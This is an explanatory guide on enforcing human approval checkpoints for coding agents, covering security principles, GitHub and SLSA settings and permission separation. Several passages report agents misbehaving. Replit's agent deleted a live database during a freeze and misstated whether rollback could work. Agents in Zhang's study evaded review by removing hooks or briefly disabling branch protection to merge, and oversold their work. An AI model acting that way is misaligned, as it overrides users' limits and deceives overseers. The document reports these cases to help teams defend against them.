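The audits could also make engineers scapegoats for a system that management pushed them to build too quickly. Bodkin and colleagues respond that responsibility is collective and that a failure must not affect anyone's performance review. This may be hard to uphold, because a failed audit can stop a release that many people are waiting for, and everyone in the meeting will know who couldn't answer. But some pressure may be useful, since they cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

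The scheme is untested. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. That is roughly 45 auditor hours per audit, far more than the shop could spare, but a colleague could still ask the engineer a few of the same questions before the address script runs.

If the pilot found few gaps, that could mean that staff understand their work or that the audits don't detect misunderstanding. Bodkin and colleagues concede that the pilot couldn't distinguish between the two. One test would be to include volunteers who pose as the team behind work they had no part in. If the volunteers passed, the audit would not be measuring understanding.

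## What stops an agent from bypassing a checkpoint?

If the release agent runs the address script without asking, an engineer who would have spotted the fault has no chance to stop it. An instruction to ask first may not prevent this, but an enforced checkpoint would, such as a database that rejects the script until the engineer's approval is on record.

Because instructions usually work, people can easily rely on them too much. If the shop releases 240 times a year and the agent asks for approval first 99% of the time, the shop should expect two or three unapproved releases a year. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91%. The approval log would not show these lapses, because it contains only the requests the agent made.

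Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes mechanical gates, which block an action until a condition holds, from attentional gates, which show a person the evidence and require a decision. A production release may need a mechanical gate to hold the release and an attentional gate to get the engineer's judgement. Jarmak argues that an agent's memory of a rule is neither kind of gate, because remembering a rule doesn't block anything.

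### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers worked on a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the threat as a malicious user who has legitimate access and writes programs to take control of the machine. Keeping outsiders out doesn't stop such a user. A coding agent also has legitimate access, through the account and tools it uses for its work. The comparison holds even if the agent isn't malicious, because the defence Anderson describes doesn't depend on why a program attempts something it shouldn't.

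The defence is a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a table with users and programs down the side, resources across the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the shop's table, the release agent's row would have "deploy" under staging and nothing under the production database.

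Anderson requires the mechanism that does the checking to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism, and somebody has to verify them to the same standard. If the mechanism is too large to examine, nobody can know whether it meets the other two requirements. Anderson found that a commercial operating system of the time failed the last two requirements, because it suspended an important memory check while working on a user's behalf and ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions.

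Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One is complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when people often work around the normal controls. They also advise caution about reusing the result of an earlier check, since that authority may have changed.

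Another principle is fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice, because they usually block legitimate work and somebody soon complains. If the system instead permitted everything except what is on a list, a mistake in the list would let something through, and people might never notice in normal use.

Saltzer and Schroeder also ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. To answer that, someone must check whether O'Hara has permission, whether O'Hara can change who has permission, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. Similarly, an agent that isn't on the list of who may deploy, but can edit that list, could add itself.

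These principles are old, but software doesn't necessarily follow them. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

The theory also covers only part of what a human checkpoint does. Engineers can test whether a reference monitor looks up an answer correctly, but nobody can completely test a person's judgement. The closest term to a human checkpoint in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary is "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement.

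### Six requirements for a checkpoint

These ideas lead to a six-requirement test for coding agents. The first five requirements adapt the security principles, and the sixth draws on research into human oversight.

1. **Something outside the agent enforces the checkpoint.** The system that refuses the action runs under an account that the agent cannot use.
2. **The checkpoint covers every route to the protected action.** Guarding the release process achieves little if the agent also holds a password for the live database.
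3. **The checkpoint blocks when a component fails.** If the approval system crashes or nobody answers, the action waits.
4. **The agent cannot edit the rules.** The rules include the list of approvers, the code that performs the check, and the settings that control who may change either.
5. **The approval applies to exactly what will run.** An approval is a remembered check, so it should lapse if anyone changes the script afterwards.
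6. **The approver can halt the work.** A refusal must stop the action, and the approver must have time to refuse.

Anderson's point about size applies to all six requirements, because a team can't confirm that a checkpoint meets them if the checkpoint is too complicated to examine.

An overseer needs more than a stop button to halt the work. Jarmak uses a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant evidence, freedom to exercise judgement, and the intention to do the job. An engineer with too much to review may have the power to refuse a release but little freedom to use it. Jarmak also cites Green, who in 2022 compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally couldn't perform the functions the policies gave them. Jarmak notes that code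 review is a more favourable case because a reviewer can read the exact change, run tests and delay the merge.

### Two designs for the shop

Suppose the shop first builds a simple checkpoint. The release agent holds the production password and has instructions to ask before releasing anything or changing customer data. A hook in the agent's repository messages the engineer, waits ten minutes for a reply, and lets the work go ahead if none comes.

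This design fails all six requirements, though it would look fine in a demonstration because the agent would ask the engineer and wait for an answer before releasing. In the alternative design, a separate release service holds the production password, and the agent can only submit requests to it.

| Requirement | Simple design | Release service |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement outside the agent | The hook runs in the agent's own environment | The service runs under its own account |
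| Every route | The agent's password also opens the database directly | The database accepts changes only from the service, including during maintenance |
| Failure of a component | Silence counts as approval after ten minutes | Without a recorded approval, nothing runs |
| Control of the rules | The agent can edit the hook | Only two engineers can change the rules, and the service logs each change |
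| What the approval covers | A task name, "address update" | One exact version of the script |
| Power to halt | A refusal after ten minutes comes too late | The engineer can refuse, cancel or stop the script partway |

The agent submits the address script to the release service, which stores a copy that the agent can't alter. The service also calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character of the script. The engineer reads the stored copy and approves it from their own account. Before running the script, the service calculates the fingerprint again and stops if it doesn't match the approved one.

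The service then updates 1,000 customers at a time and keeps their old addresses. If the shop has 50,000 customers and the courier's labels start printing badly after the first batch, the engineer can stop the update with only 2% of the addresses changed, and restore those. A stop button would be almost useless if the script instead rewrote every address in a few seconds.

This design passes, but when the service is down, the shop can't release even an urgent fix. Jarmak recommends an emergency path that leaves a lasting record of who took responsibility and why, what the exception allowed, what people knew when they decided, and what they have to do afterwards. In the shop, only an engineer should be able to use that path, or it becomes another way for the agent to reach production.

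### Testing whether a gate works

A checkpoint's design can meet all six requirements even if the running system doesn't. Jarmak therefore recommends tracing an action from the request to the final change and causing the failures that the gate is supposed to handle. The shop could reject a request, edit a script after approval, let a request expire, and switch off the approval system, checking each time whether the action still goes ahead. It should run these tests in an isolated copy of the system, because a failed test on the live one would be an incident.

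Jarmak's own approval queue failed such an audit. Jarmak had designed it to reserve certain decisions for a person, but some components were missing, and scripts could bypass the path where they should have waited. The queue also didn't reliably link the proposal a person had reviewed to the command that ran.

In another of Jarmak's systems, a hook was supposed to prevent an agent from changing code until there was a reproducible failure to fix. When a program the hook needed was missing, the hook stopped enforcing the rule. Jarmak calls this a fail-open gate. Both cases come from one engineer's systems, so they don't show how common such faults are. But they occurred even though Jarmak had thought carefully about gates, so other teams have good reason to test theirs.

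### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was using the agent to build an app and had told it to change nothing. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

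According to SaaStr's account, Replit's design made a code freeze impossible to enforce. The app also used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised. The agent needed that database to build and test the app, so it could also delete the live records, and the warnings were the only safeguard against this.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" in a post that SFist (2025) reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. SaaStr describes this as lying, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups, so it may have been wrong. Either way, a customer who trusted the agent's answer might have given up on recovering the data.

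Replit responded by changing what the agent could access. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves.

The restriction on Replit's own production database is much stronger than a warning in capitals, but it wouldn't protect a database from another provider, which the documentation says some apps use. A user can also approve a harmful change. For example, if someone renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, publishing drops the data in it. Protecting the database also doesn't enforce a code freeze, which SaaStr still considered an open problem after Replit announced its fixes.

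Agents have improved since mid-2025, and a newer one might have obeyed the warnings. But because the database was shared, a single mistake could still have deleted the live data.

### The oversight inversion

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a less noticeable failure. Weber, who has a background in software engineering, used a coding agent to write all the code for an exam-grading application. Each change was supposed to begin with a written specification and include tests, and Weber then checked the running software on real data.

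On the fifth day, Weber added a rule that every change must go through a pull request, but nothing enforced it. While repairing around fifteen screens that had started showing wrong or empty results, the agent proposed, edited and committed changes over many steps in a single turn, without following the new rule. Only five of that day's 39 code commits (13%) had a specification, and eight user interface changes went out without a test. Nobody noticed the problem as it happened, although it was clear from the commit record afterwards.

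The next day, Weber added a guard that prevented the agent from writing to the main branch. Every code commit then reached main through a pull request. Of the next 27 code changes, 26 (96%) had a test and 22 (81%) had a specification.

Weber and colleagues call this problem the oversight inversion. Older autocomplete tools suggested a few words or lines at a time, so every change went through the developer, who couldn't skip oversight and needed no extra effort to provide it. When an agent commits many changes by itself, oversight happens only if somebody enforces it. No single step looks like a violation, so the agent can drift far from the process before a person intervenes. The grading application had a stricter rule than the process that built it, since a teacher had to accept or override every grade the AI proposed.

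The before-and-after comparison involves one developer on one project, and Weber and colleagues call it anecdotal. Weber also knew about the lapse by then and may have supervised more closely. Still, the pattern of compliance suggests that the guard mattered. All changes went through pull requests, as the guard required, but about a fifth still lacked a specification, which it apparently didn't check for.

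The guard also couldn't ensure that the tests were adequate. In one serious defect, edits to one exam appeared in another. Several hundred tests had passed, but a person found the problem while using the software.

A guard would not have prevented the broken screens either, because the decision that led to them did reach a person. Weber had suggested moving the scoring rules into one shared place, but the agent confidently advised against it as over-engineering, and she accepted its advice over her own judgement. Each screen therefore kept its own copy of the rules, and the copies stopped matching when the application gained a second way of grading.

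### How often agents weaken the checks on them

Zhang's study at Transluce reports a rate as well as examples. It defines monitor evasion as weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, and overselling as making the work look better to the user than the evidence supports. It counts a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. An AI model judged each session, a second model challenged the severe findings, and researchers checked samples by hand.

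The rates of around 2% come from the public SWE-chat sessions. They were far lower in Transluce's own work.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |

Across both collections, about 1% of sessions contained severe evasion and about 1% contained severe overselling. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules for the agent to break. The evasion rate may be too high for a team without such rules, but too low for a team that relies on checkpoints, because many sessions had no review or monitoring to evade. If only a quarter of the SWE-chat sessions had either, for example, the severe evasion rate among those would be 7.6%.

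The agents mostly seem to have been overeager. Zhang reports that they often called skipping a check "pragmatic", especially when they considered the change minor. They did this even when the user's instruction files told them to follow a process, and Zhang concludes that such files are not a sufficient safeguard.

Some agents also disabled real checks. In one session, a hook blocked an agent from making changes itself, and the agent removed what triggered the hook. In another, an agent removed the review requirement on a main branch, merged its code and then restored the requirement. Anyone who inspected the settings later would have seen nothing wrong. To prevent this, a team has to keep the rules where the agent can't change them. A log of every change to the rules would reveal any attempt that succeeded.

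An agent can also get past a checkpoint by overstating what it has done, if the checkpoint relies on the agent's own reports. If a release requires passing tests, the result should come from the system that ran them, because the agent's statement that they passed is not independent evidence.

These rates are approximate. The judge saw only the transcripts, and some users may have been happy for the agent to skip a step. Omissions, such as never starting a required review, are harder to detect than active interference, so the study may have missed some.

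Instructions are still worth writing because they can cover situations that nobody has built a rule for and can save an agent from spending an hour on work that a checkpoint will reject. But instructions that fail even 1% of the time are a poor way to control actions the shop couldn't easily undo.

### What "cannot bypass" means

When the shop says its release agent cannot bypass the engineer, it means that none of the routes the team has listed leads to production without approval, as long as the release service works correctly. The list might include the release process, direct database logins, the cloud provider's control panel, backup and restore jobs, scheduled tasks, and code that changes data when a new version starts. If the team has forgotten a route, the addresses may be unprotected even if all the other controls work.

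Saltzer and Schroeder explain why nobody can guarantee that a system will prevent all unauthorised use. This is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would mean showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder write that "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", and offer their principles as ways to make flaws fewer and less serious.

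Testing has the same limit. In 1972, organisations already hired teams of experts to break into their systems. Anderson points out that if such a team fails, the system's security is still unknown, because the result depends on the team's skill. If the shop tests six routes and finds them all blocked, it still doesn't know whether other routes are open.

The enforcer also depends on other things working. Anderson's reference monitor requires that the system identify its users correctly, that communications and equipment be protected, and that the hardware work. The shop's release service requires that no agent can use the engineer's account, and that the database and cloud provider enforce permissions correctly. The engineers can keep the service itself small enough to read in an afternoon, but they have to take the provider's software largely on trust.

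A list of routes also goes out of date. Giving an agent a new tool or password, or connecting another service to the database, may create a new way to reach customers' addresses. The shop should therefore review its list and repeat its tests each time it grants new access, before an agent uses that access.

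## How are mandatory approvals built?

The shop would have to write its own release service, but a code host already supplies most of the parts. GitHub can hold a merge or a deployment until somebody approves it. The settings determine whether anyone can bypass that approval, and several of the strictest ones are optional.

### Approval before merging

On a protected branch, GitHub accepts only changes that meet conditions an administrator has set. Administrators write these conditions as branch protection rules or as a ruleset, which GitHub's *About rulesets* describes as a named list of rules for one or more repositories. The shop would start by requiring every change to main to arrive through a pull request. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that this requirement alone doesn't mean anyone has to approve the pull request.

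The administrator therefore also sets how many approvals a pull request needs. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, only approvals from people with write access count, and GitHub blocks the merge until there are enough. The author can't approve their own pull request. A reviewer can also block the merge by requesting changes, but if that reviewer is away, anyone with write access can dismiss the review unless the administrator has restricted who can.

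For sensitive files, the administrator can require approval from a code owner. If a file has several owners, any one of them can approve. Another rule can require approvals from up to 15 teams, each with its own list of files. The shop could require two approvals from its database team whenever a pull request edits a script that changes customer data. If the administrator sets the number of required approvals to zero, GitHub adds the team to the pull request but doesn't wait for its approval. The list of code owners is a file in the repository, so it needs an owner too, or a pull request could change it without a code owner's approval.

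An approval should also lapse when the code changes. GitHub records the diff when a reviewer approves a pull request. An optional setting cancels the approval if a later push alters that diff, and the pull request then needs a new approval before it can merge. A milder setting keeps old approvals, but someone other than whoever pushed last must approve the latest version. GitHub offers this as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, but says cancelling old approvals is safer for teams worried about unapproved content being added to an approved pull request.

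Before an update in 2023, GitHub could combine approvals from different pull requests, so a branch that required review could accept a change without an approved pull request, according to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023).

Any person or tool with write access, including an agent, can set the result of a required test on GitHub. The administrator can prevent this by accepting the result only from a named app. GitHub also counts a skipped test as a pass, so the team should check that its important tests always run.

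GitLab, another code host, also has protected branches. The UK Health Security Agency's standard, *Branch protection rules*, covers both hosts. On GitHub, it requires that changes get at least one approval, that old approvals be cancelled, that the latest push be approved, and that no one bypass the pull request. On GitLab, it also lets only people with the Maintainer role merge. GitHub never lets authors approve their own changes, but GitLab leaves that choice to each project, which matters for separation of duties.

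### Changes made by GitHub's own agent

The ban on approving one's own change is based on the assumption that the author is a person. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and the agent opens the pull request, the engineer isn't formally the author and could approve it alone.

GitHub has closed this gap for Copilot cloud agent by requiring approval from someone other than the person who requested the work. *Review output from Copilot* says the requester's approval doesn't count toward the required number, while GitHub's guide to the agent's risks says the requester can't approve at all. The agent itself can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own draft as ready for review.

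This protection works only if the repository requires approvals. Otherwise, a person still has to merge the agent's work, but it can be the person who wrote the prompt. GitHub states the rule only for its own agent, so a team that gives another company's agent a separate account should test whether the person who prompted it can provide the only approval.

Under this rule, the shop now needs at least two engineers. If one engineer requests all eight of the day's pull requests, a colleague has to review them, which takes half the colleague's day at half an hour each.

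Administrators can loosen these requirements. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) announced that they could exempt the agent from chosen rulesets. At the time, the agent couldn't sign its commits, and a rule it couldn't meet would disable it entirely. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) reports that the agent now signs every commit, so teams that exempted it for this reason can probably withdraw the exemption. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a further option, off by default, that lets a separate Copilot reviewing tool give approvals that count toward the requirement.

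### Approval before deployment

For deployments, GitHub uses environments, which are named targets such as staging and production with their own rules and secrets. When a job targets a protected environment, GitHub pauses the job and notifies the reviewers. If one approves, the job continues, and if one rejects it, the workflow fails. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that the job can't read the environment's secrets until a reviewer approves. If the production password is stored only in those secrets, an unapproved job can't reach production.

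An administrator can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, but only one has to approve, so a longer list makes approval easier to get. Originally, reviewers could approve deployments they had started. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) introduced a setting that prevents this, but an administrator has to turn it on. It blocks only the person or agent that started the deployment, so if the shop's release agent starts it, the engineer who instructed the agent can presumably still approve it.

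The administrator can also add a waiting period of between one minute and 30 days. This gives people time to study the results from staging and cancel the release, but if nobody looks, the deployment goes ahead when the time runs out. By contrast, when a rule consults an outside system, GitHub says the job waits up to 30 days for a response. If none arrives, the job fails and the release doesn't go ahead.

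Another rule limits which branches can deploy. If the shop chooses "protected branches only" but hasn't protected any branches, every branch can deploy. The shop can avoid this by naming main in the rule.

Cost may be an obstacle for a small company. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers and waiting periods work only for public repositories. A company with private code would need the Enterprise plan or its own release service.

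### Signed proof of review

Approvals on GitHub won't protect production if someone can deploy a package built elsewhere. A stricter release system therefore rejects any package without signed proof of where it came from and who reviewed the code. The digital signature lets the system check who issued the proof and whether anyone has altered it since.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a security standard that covers software from source code to release. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels for source code. Level 1 requires version control, Level 2 a reliable history with tamper-resistant records, Level 3 continuously enforced rules, and Level 4 review by two people. At Level 2 and above, the code host must issue a record of how each version came to exist, who contributed to it and which rules applied. The host must create this record when the change happens.

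The release system can then check a package in three steps. First, it calculates the package's fingerprint and finds the build system's signed statement for it, which names the commit the package was built from. Next, it finds the code host's signed statement that this commit went through the required review. Finally, it verifies both signatures and refuses the package if either statement is missing or the commits don't match. According to SLSA, the aim is to be able to assume that a review of the source code still applies to the finished software.

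The signatures are just as valid if the reviewer approved the change unread.

### Two-party review and automated accounts

Under Level 4, two trusted people must agree to a change before it is merged into a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must approve the final version, including any edits made during review, and an approval for one branch doesn't count for another.

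SLSA defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A coding agent that uploads a change isn't a trusted person, so the standard, read literally, requires two human reviewers. But GitHub's rule for Copilot can be satisfied by one reviewer plus a requester who never opened the code. An organisation could argue that the requester is the real uploader, but that would be a very loose reading of "agreed to". Requiring two approvals is safer, and because GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval, this involves three people.

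The standard allows a permanent exception for a "trusted robot", such as a bot that copies code between repositories. The organisation must define where the robot may act and ensure that no single person can influence its identity or codebase. A coding agent might formally meet these conditions, because one engineer can't rewrite its software. However, an exception would let an engineer put almost any change into main alone by prompting the agent to write it, which two-party review is supposed to prevent. Bots that do the same narrow job every time are much better candidates.

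SLSA also requires rules to be enforced continuously. If an administrator turns a rule off and a change is merged while it is off, the record of enforcement for that rule is broken and has to start again from a new version. Such a record would expose the agent in Zhang's study that turned off a review requirement just long enough to merge its code.

### One change through the whole chain

Suppose the shop requires two approvals, and its engineer asks an agent for the script that rewrites customer addresses. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, identifies each commit by a fingerprint of its contents and history. We shorten each fingerprint to four characters here.

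The agent pushes version 4c1e to a branch called address-format. Two colleagues read the diff and approve it. The agent then tidies the script and pushes version 9b07, which has a bug that drops the second line of each address, where customers put their flat numbers. Because the diff has changed, GitHub cancels both approvals. The colleagues read the new version, spot the missing line and ask for a fix. They approve the corrected version, d352, and one of them merges it, which creates commit e6a8 on main.

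The code host signs a statement that e6a8 had two-party review. The build system produces a package from e6a8 and signs a statement linking the two. The team tries the package on staging, and the engineer approves its release. Before the release starts, someone merges an unrelated change, which moves main to 71fd. The release system still deploys the package built from e6a8, because that is the package the engineer approved.

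A branch name would not have been enough to identify the code, because a branch is a label that moves to each new version.

| Step | What the approval covers | What happens if it covers only a name |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The diff the colleagues read | "address-format" is approved, so 9b07 merges unread and customers lose their flat numbers |
| Build | Commit e6a8 | The build takes "main", which may already be 71fd |
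| Release | The package tested on staging | The job fetches the package labelled "latest", which nobody has tried on staging |

The Open Source Security Foundation's recommendation *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns about the first of these failures, whether the late change is a mistake or an attack. The failure in the last row is easier to overlook because colleagues may well have reviewed 71fd before it merged. But the engineer approved the release based on staging results for different code.

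Even if the merged diff exactly matches the one reviewers approved, the resulting program can still fail, because GitHub records approval of the diff and not of the whole program. For example, if one pull request changes the address format and another adds a courier export that expects the old format, each diff can look fine separately, but the two can fail together. GitHub can require each branch to include the latest version of main before its tests count, or use a merge queue, which tests changes in combination. Either option can catch this failure only if a test covers the export.

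### Who can skip the approval?

A team can set up all of this and still let some people ignore it. These are GitHub's starting positions.

| Setting | If nobody changes it |
|---|---|
| Branch protection rules for administrators | Administrators are exempt |
| Deployment rules for administrators | Administrators can force a deployment |
| Cancelling approvals when the diff changes | Old approvals still count |
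| Approving a deployment one started | A listed reviewer can do it |
| Force pushes, which can replace a branch's history | GitHub blocks them on protected branches |

The first two are the most important, particularly if an agent works through an administrator's account. An administrator can close both exemptions.

Rulesets do not automatically exempt administrators. Each ruleset has a list of who may bypass it, which can include roles, teams and apps, and since May 2026 also individual users and service accounts, according to GitHub (2026). Those with an ordinary bypass must choose to use it each time, which leaves a prominent trace in the audit records. The rule is never applied to those with an exemption. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) says an exemption "silently skips enforcement" and suggests it for trusted, high-volume automation. For a coding agent, which also produces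 high volumes, a silent exemption would remove the record a team most needs if the agent makes a mistake.

If a bot needs an exception, the team can layer its rules. In an example from GitHub (2023), one ruleset requires pull requests and has an empty bypass list, while a second requires passing tests and exempts the bot. The bot can skip the tests but still has to open a pull request. The team should put its required approvals in the ruleset with the empty bypass list.

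When teams keep a way around the approval rules, it is usually for emergencies. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* explains that an administrator who is allowed to override a deployment rule enters a comment, confirms that they understand the consequences and starts the waiting jobs. No second person has to agree. The shop could turn this off and keep two engineers on call instead, or allow it and have a colleague review each override the next morning. Either way, it should count the overrides. If 12 of the year's 240 releases used one, approval was mandatory for only 95% of releases, and the exceptions were probably rushed.

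Somebody must also be able to change the rules. In a repository, administrators can do this, as can anyone with a custom role that includes permission to edit them. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* explains how to edit a ruleset or disable it temporarily, so an administrator who can't bypass a rule may be able to switch it off briefly instead. The shop can make this harder by setting its rules for the whole organisation, out of reach of repository administrators, and by alerting a second engineer whenever the rules change. Anyone who can read the repository can see its active rulesets, but these don't show which rulesets were active when a particular change merged.

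### Do approvals slow releases without making them safer?

The best-known objection to mandatory approval comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery. In many organisations, a change advisory board outside the development team decides whether changes may go ahead. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by such a board, or by a senior manager outside the team, harms delivery. DORA's 2019 research also found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

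DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches less often. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and a board approves 40 changes together each week. The chance that a batch contains at least one fault is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The number of faults is the same as if the team had released each change separately, but the team has to search 40 changes to find the cause, and a rollback removes the good changes along with the bad one.

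Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a UK financial regulator's finding that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none in 2019. This is weak evidence that the boards were ineffective, since most of the changes may have been sound, and teams may prepare changes more carefully when a board will review them. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that good change management was associated with much better availability, but that sending every change to a board was not.

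These are correlations, and a company may set up a board because its systems are fragile. Still, if outside approval prevented many failures, the data would probably show some sign of it.

DORA still recommends approval through peer review during development, supported by automated tests, and says this satisfies separation of duties. A colleague who knows the code reads the diff soon after the author writes it and can ask for a fix on the spot, whereas a board member may see only a description and may be too far from the work to understand its effects. The branch rules described above enforce peer review, so on balance DORA's findings support them.

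DORA also advises against treating all changes alike and recommends making the normal process fast enough for emergencies. With a process that fast, the shop would rarely need its override.

However, these findings predate coding agents. Peer review was fast in 2019 partly because people wrote the code, and a team's output grew roughly in step with its number of reviewers. If agents submit more code than colleagues can read, peer review can take as long as approval by a weekly board and may be just as superficial.

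### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

Amazon's retail site had several outages in early March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says one reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders and another to 6.3 million. The *Financial Times* then reported on a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. In the passage quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, the note said junior and mid-level engineers needed more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

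Amazon denies this. It told *Fortune* that those engineers do not need senior sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In a public correction, Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an early version of a document for the meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

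Several outlets, citing internal documents, described a 90-day reset for roughly 335 critical retail systems, with extra approvals, more documentation and automated checks. This reset is better supported than the sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes, which remains disputed. NDTV relays a passage in which Treadwell calls the measures temporary practices that add "controlled friction". Amazon's correction doesn't mention the reset. Both accounts could be true if the extra approvals depend on which system an engineer changes and not on whether AI helped.

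Amazon has confirmed one new approval requirement in its cloud business. According to Amazon's *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, the company introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after an interruption to a single service in December 2025. Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role, not AI. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

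A sign-off rule like the reported one would be hard to run. Someone has to decide which changes count as AI-assisted, and where engineers use AI for nearly everything, almost all changes do. If 20 junior engineers each submitted four changes a day, split evenly among four senior colleagues, each senior engineer would have 20 to review. At 15 minutes per change, that would take five hours a day.

The rule might also have missed the retail incident that did involve AI. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A reviewer looking for faults in AI-written code would have found none. Amazon also says its systems let the team's error have a broader impact than it should have. Tighter limits on what one engineer's account could change might have contained the damage, even without a review.

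## How are permissions separated?

Approval rules can't stop a release agent that holds its own production credential. Two principles help a team decide who should hold which credentials. Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no person or agent can complete it alone. Least privilege means giving each person or agent only the permissions its task requires. Under these principles, the agent that writes a change can't approve it, and neither the writer nor the approver holds the credentials to release it.

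### Where the two principles come from

Separation of privilege and least privilege are among the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. For separation of privilege, they recommend that a protection mechanism require two keys where feasible, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. If different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the box. Least privilege limits the damage an error can do. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

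Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than about fraud and error in their records. In their example of a purchase, one person orders the goods, others record the delivery and the invoice, and another authorises payment, so it takes at least two people to pay for goods that never arrived. They also wanted people to change important data only through approved programs, and held that whoever creates or certifies such a program must not be allowed to run it. Under this rule, the agent that writes the shop's address script would not be allowed to run it on customers' data.

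Separation of duties and least privilege are now standard controls in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Control AC-5 requires an organisation to list the duties it needs to separate and set up access to match. For instance, NIST advises that people who manage access should not also manage the audit records. Control AC-6, on least privilege, covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes a coding agent well.

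According to NIST, separating duties reduces the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". Two employees can still defraud a company together, but they have to agree to do it. An extra agent costs much less than an extra employee but is a less independent check, because copies of one model working from the same faulty plan may all make the same mistake without any agreement. They may also approve one another's requests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites a warning that this turns separation of duties into self-approval.

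### Identities and short-lived credentials

Permissions can differ between agents only if the system can tell the agents apart. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from any employee's. An agent that works through the engineer's account has all of the engineer's permissions, and the log can't show whether the agent or the engineer acted. If all eleven agents share an account, the log lists 5,500 actions a day under one name, and the engineer can't block a misbehaving agent without blocking the other ten.

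An identity establishes which agent is acting, but not what it may do. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, each task gets a token that records the agent, the person who requested the work and the work's purpose. The agent exchanges this token for a narrower credential that works for one resource and expires soon. For example, when the shop's release agent starts a staging deployment, it could receive a credential that works only on staging and expires after 15 minutes. The staging system checks the credential on every request.

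Permissions should also depend on the job, not just the product. Jha and colleagues point out that the same coding agent can need approval for every change in one setting and work unattended in another.

Short lifetimes greatly reduce how long a leaked credential is useful. A permanent production key works for all 8,760 hours of the year. If the shop's release service gets a new 15-minute credential for each of its 240 annual releases, working credentials exist for only 60 hours, or 0.7% of the year. A credential left in a file would almost certainly have expired before an agent found it.

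But 15 minutes is long enough to delete a database, so a short-lived credential also needs narrow permissions. OpenAI adds that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. The shop's emergency procedure has to do both, because a stopped agent may have passed a token to another service where the token still works, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way.

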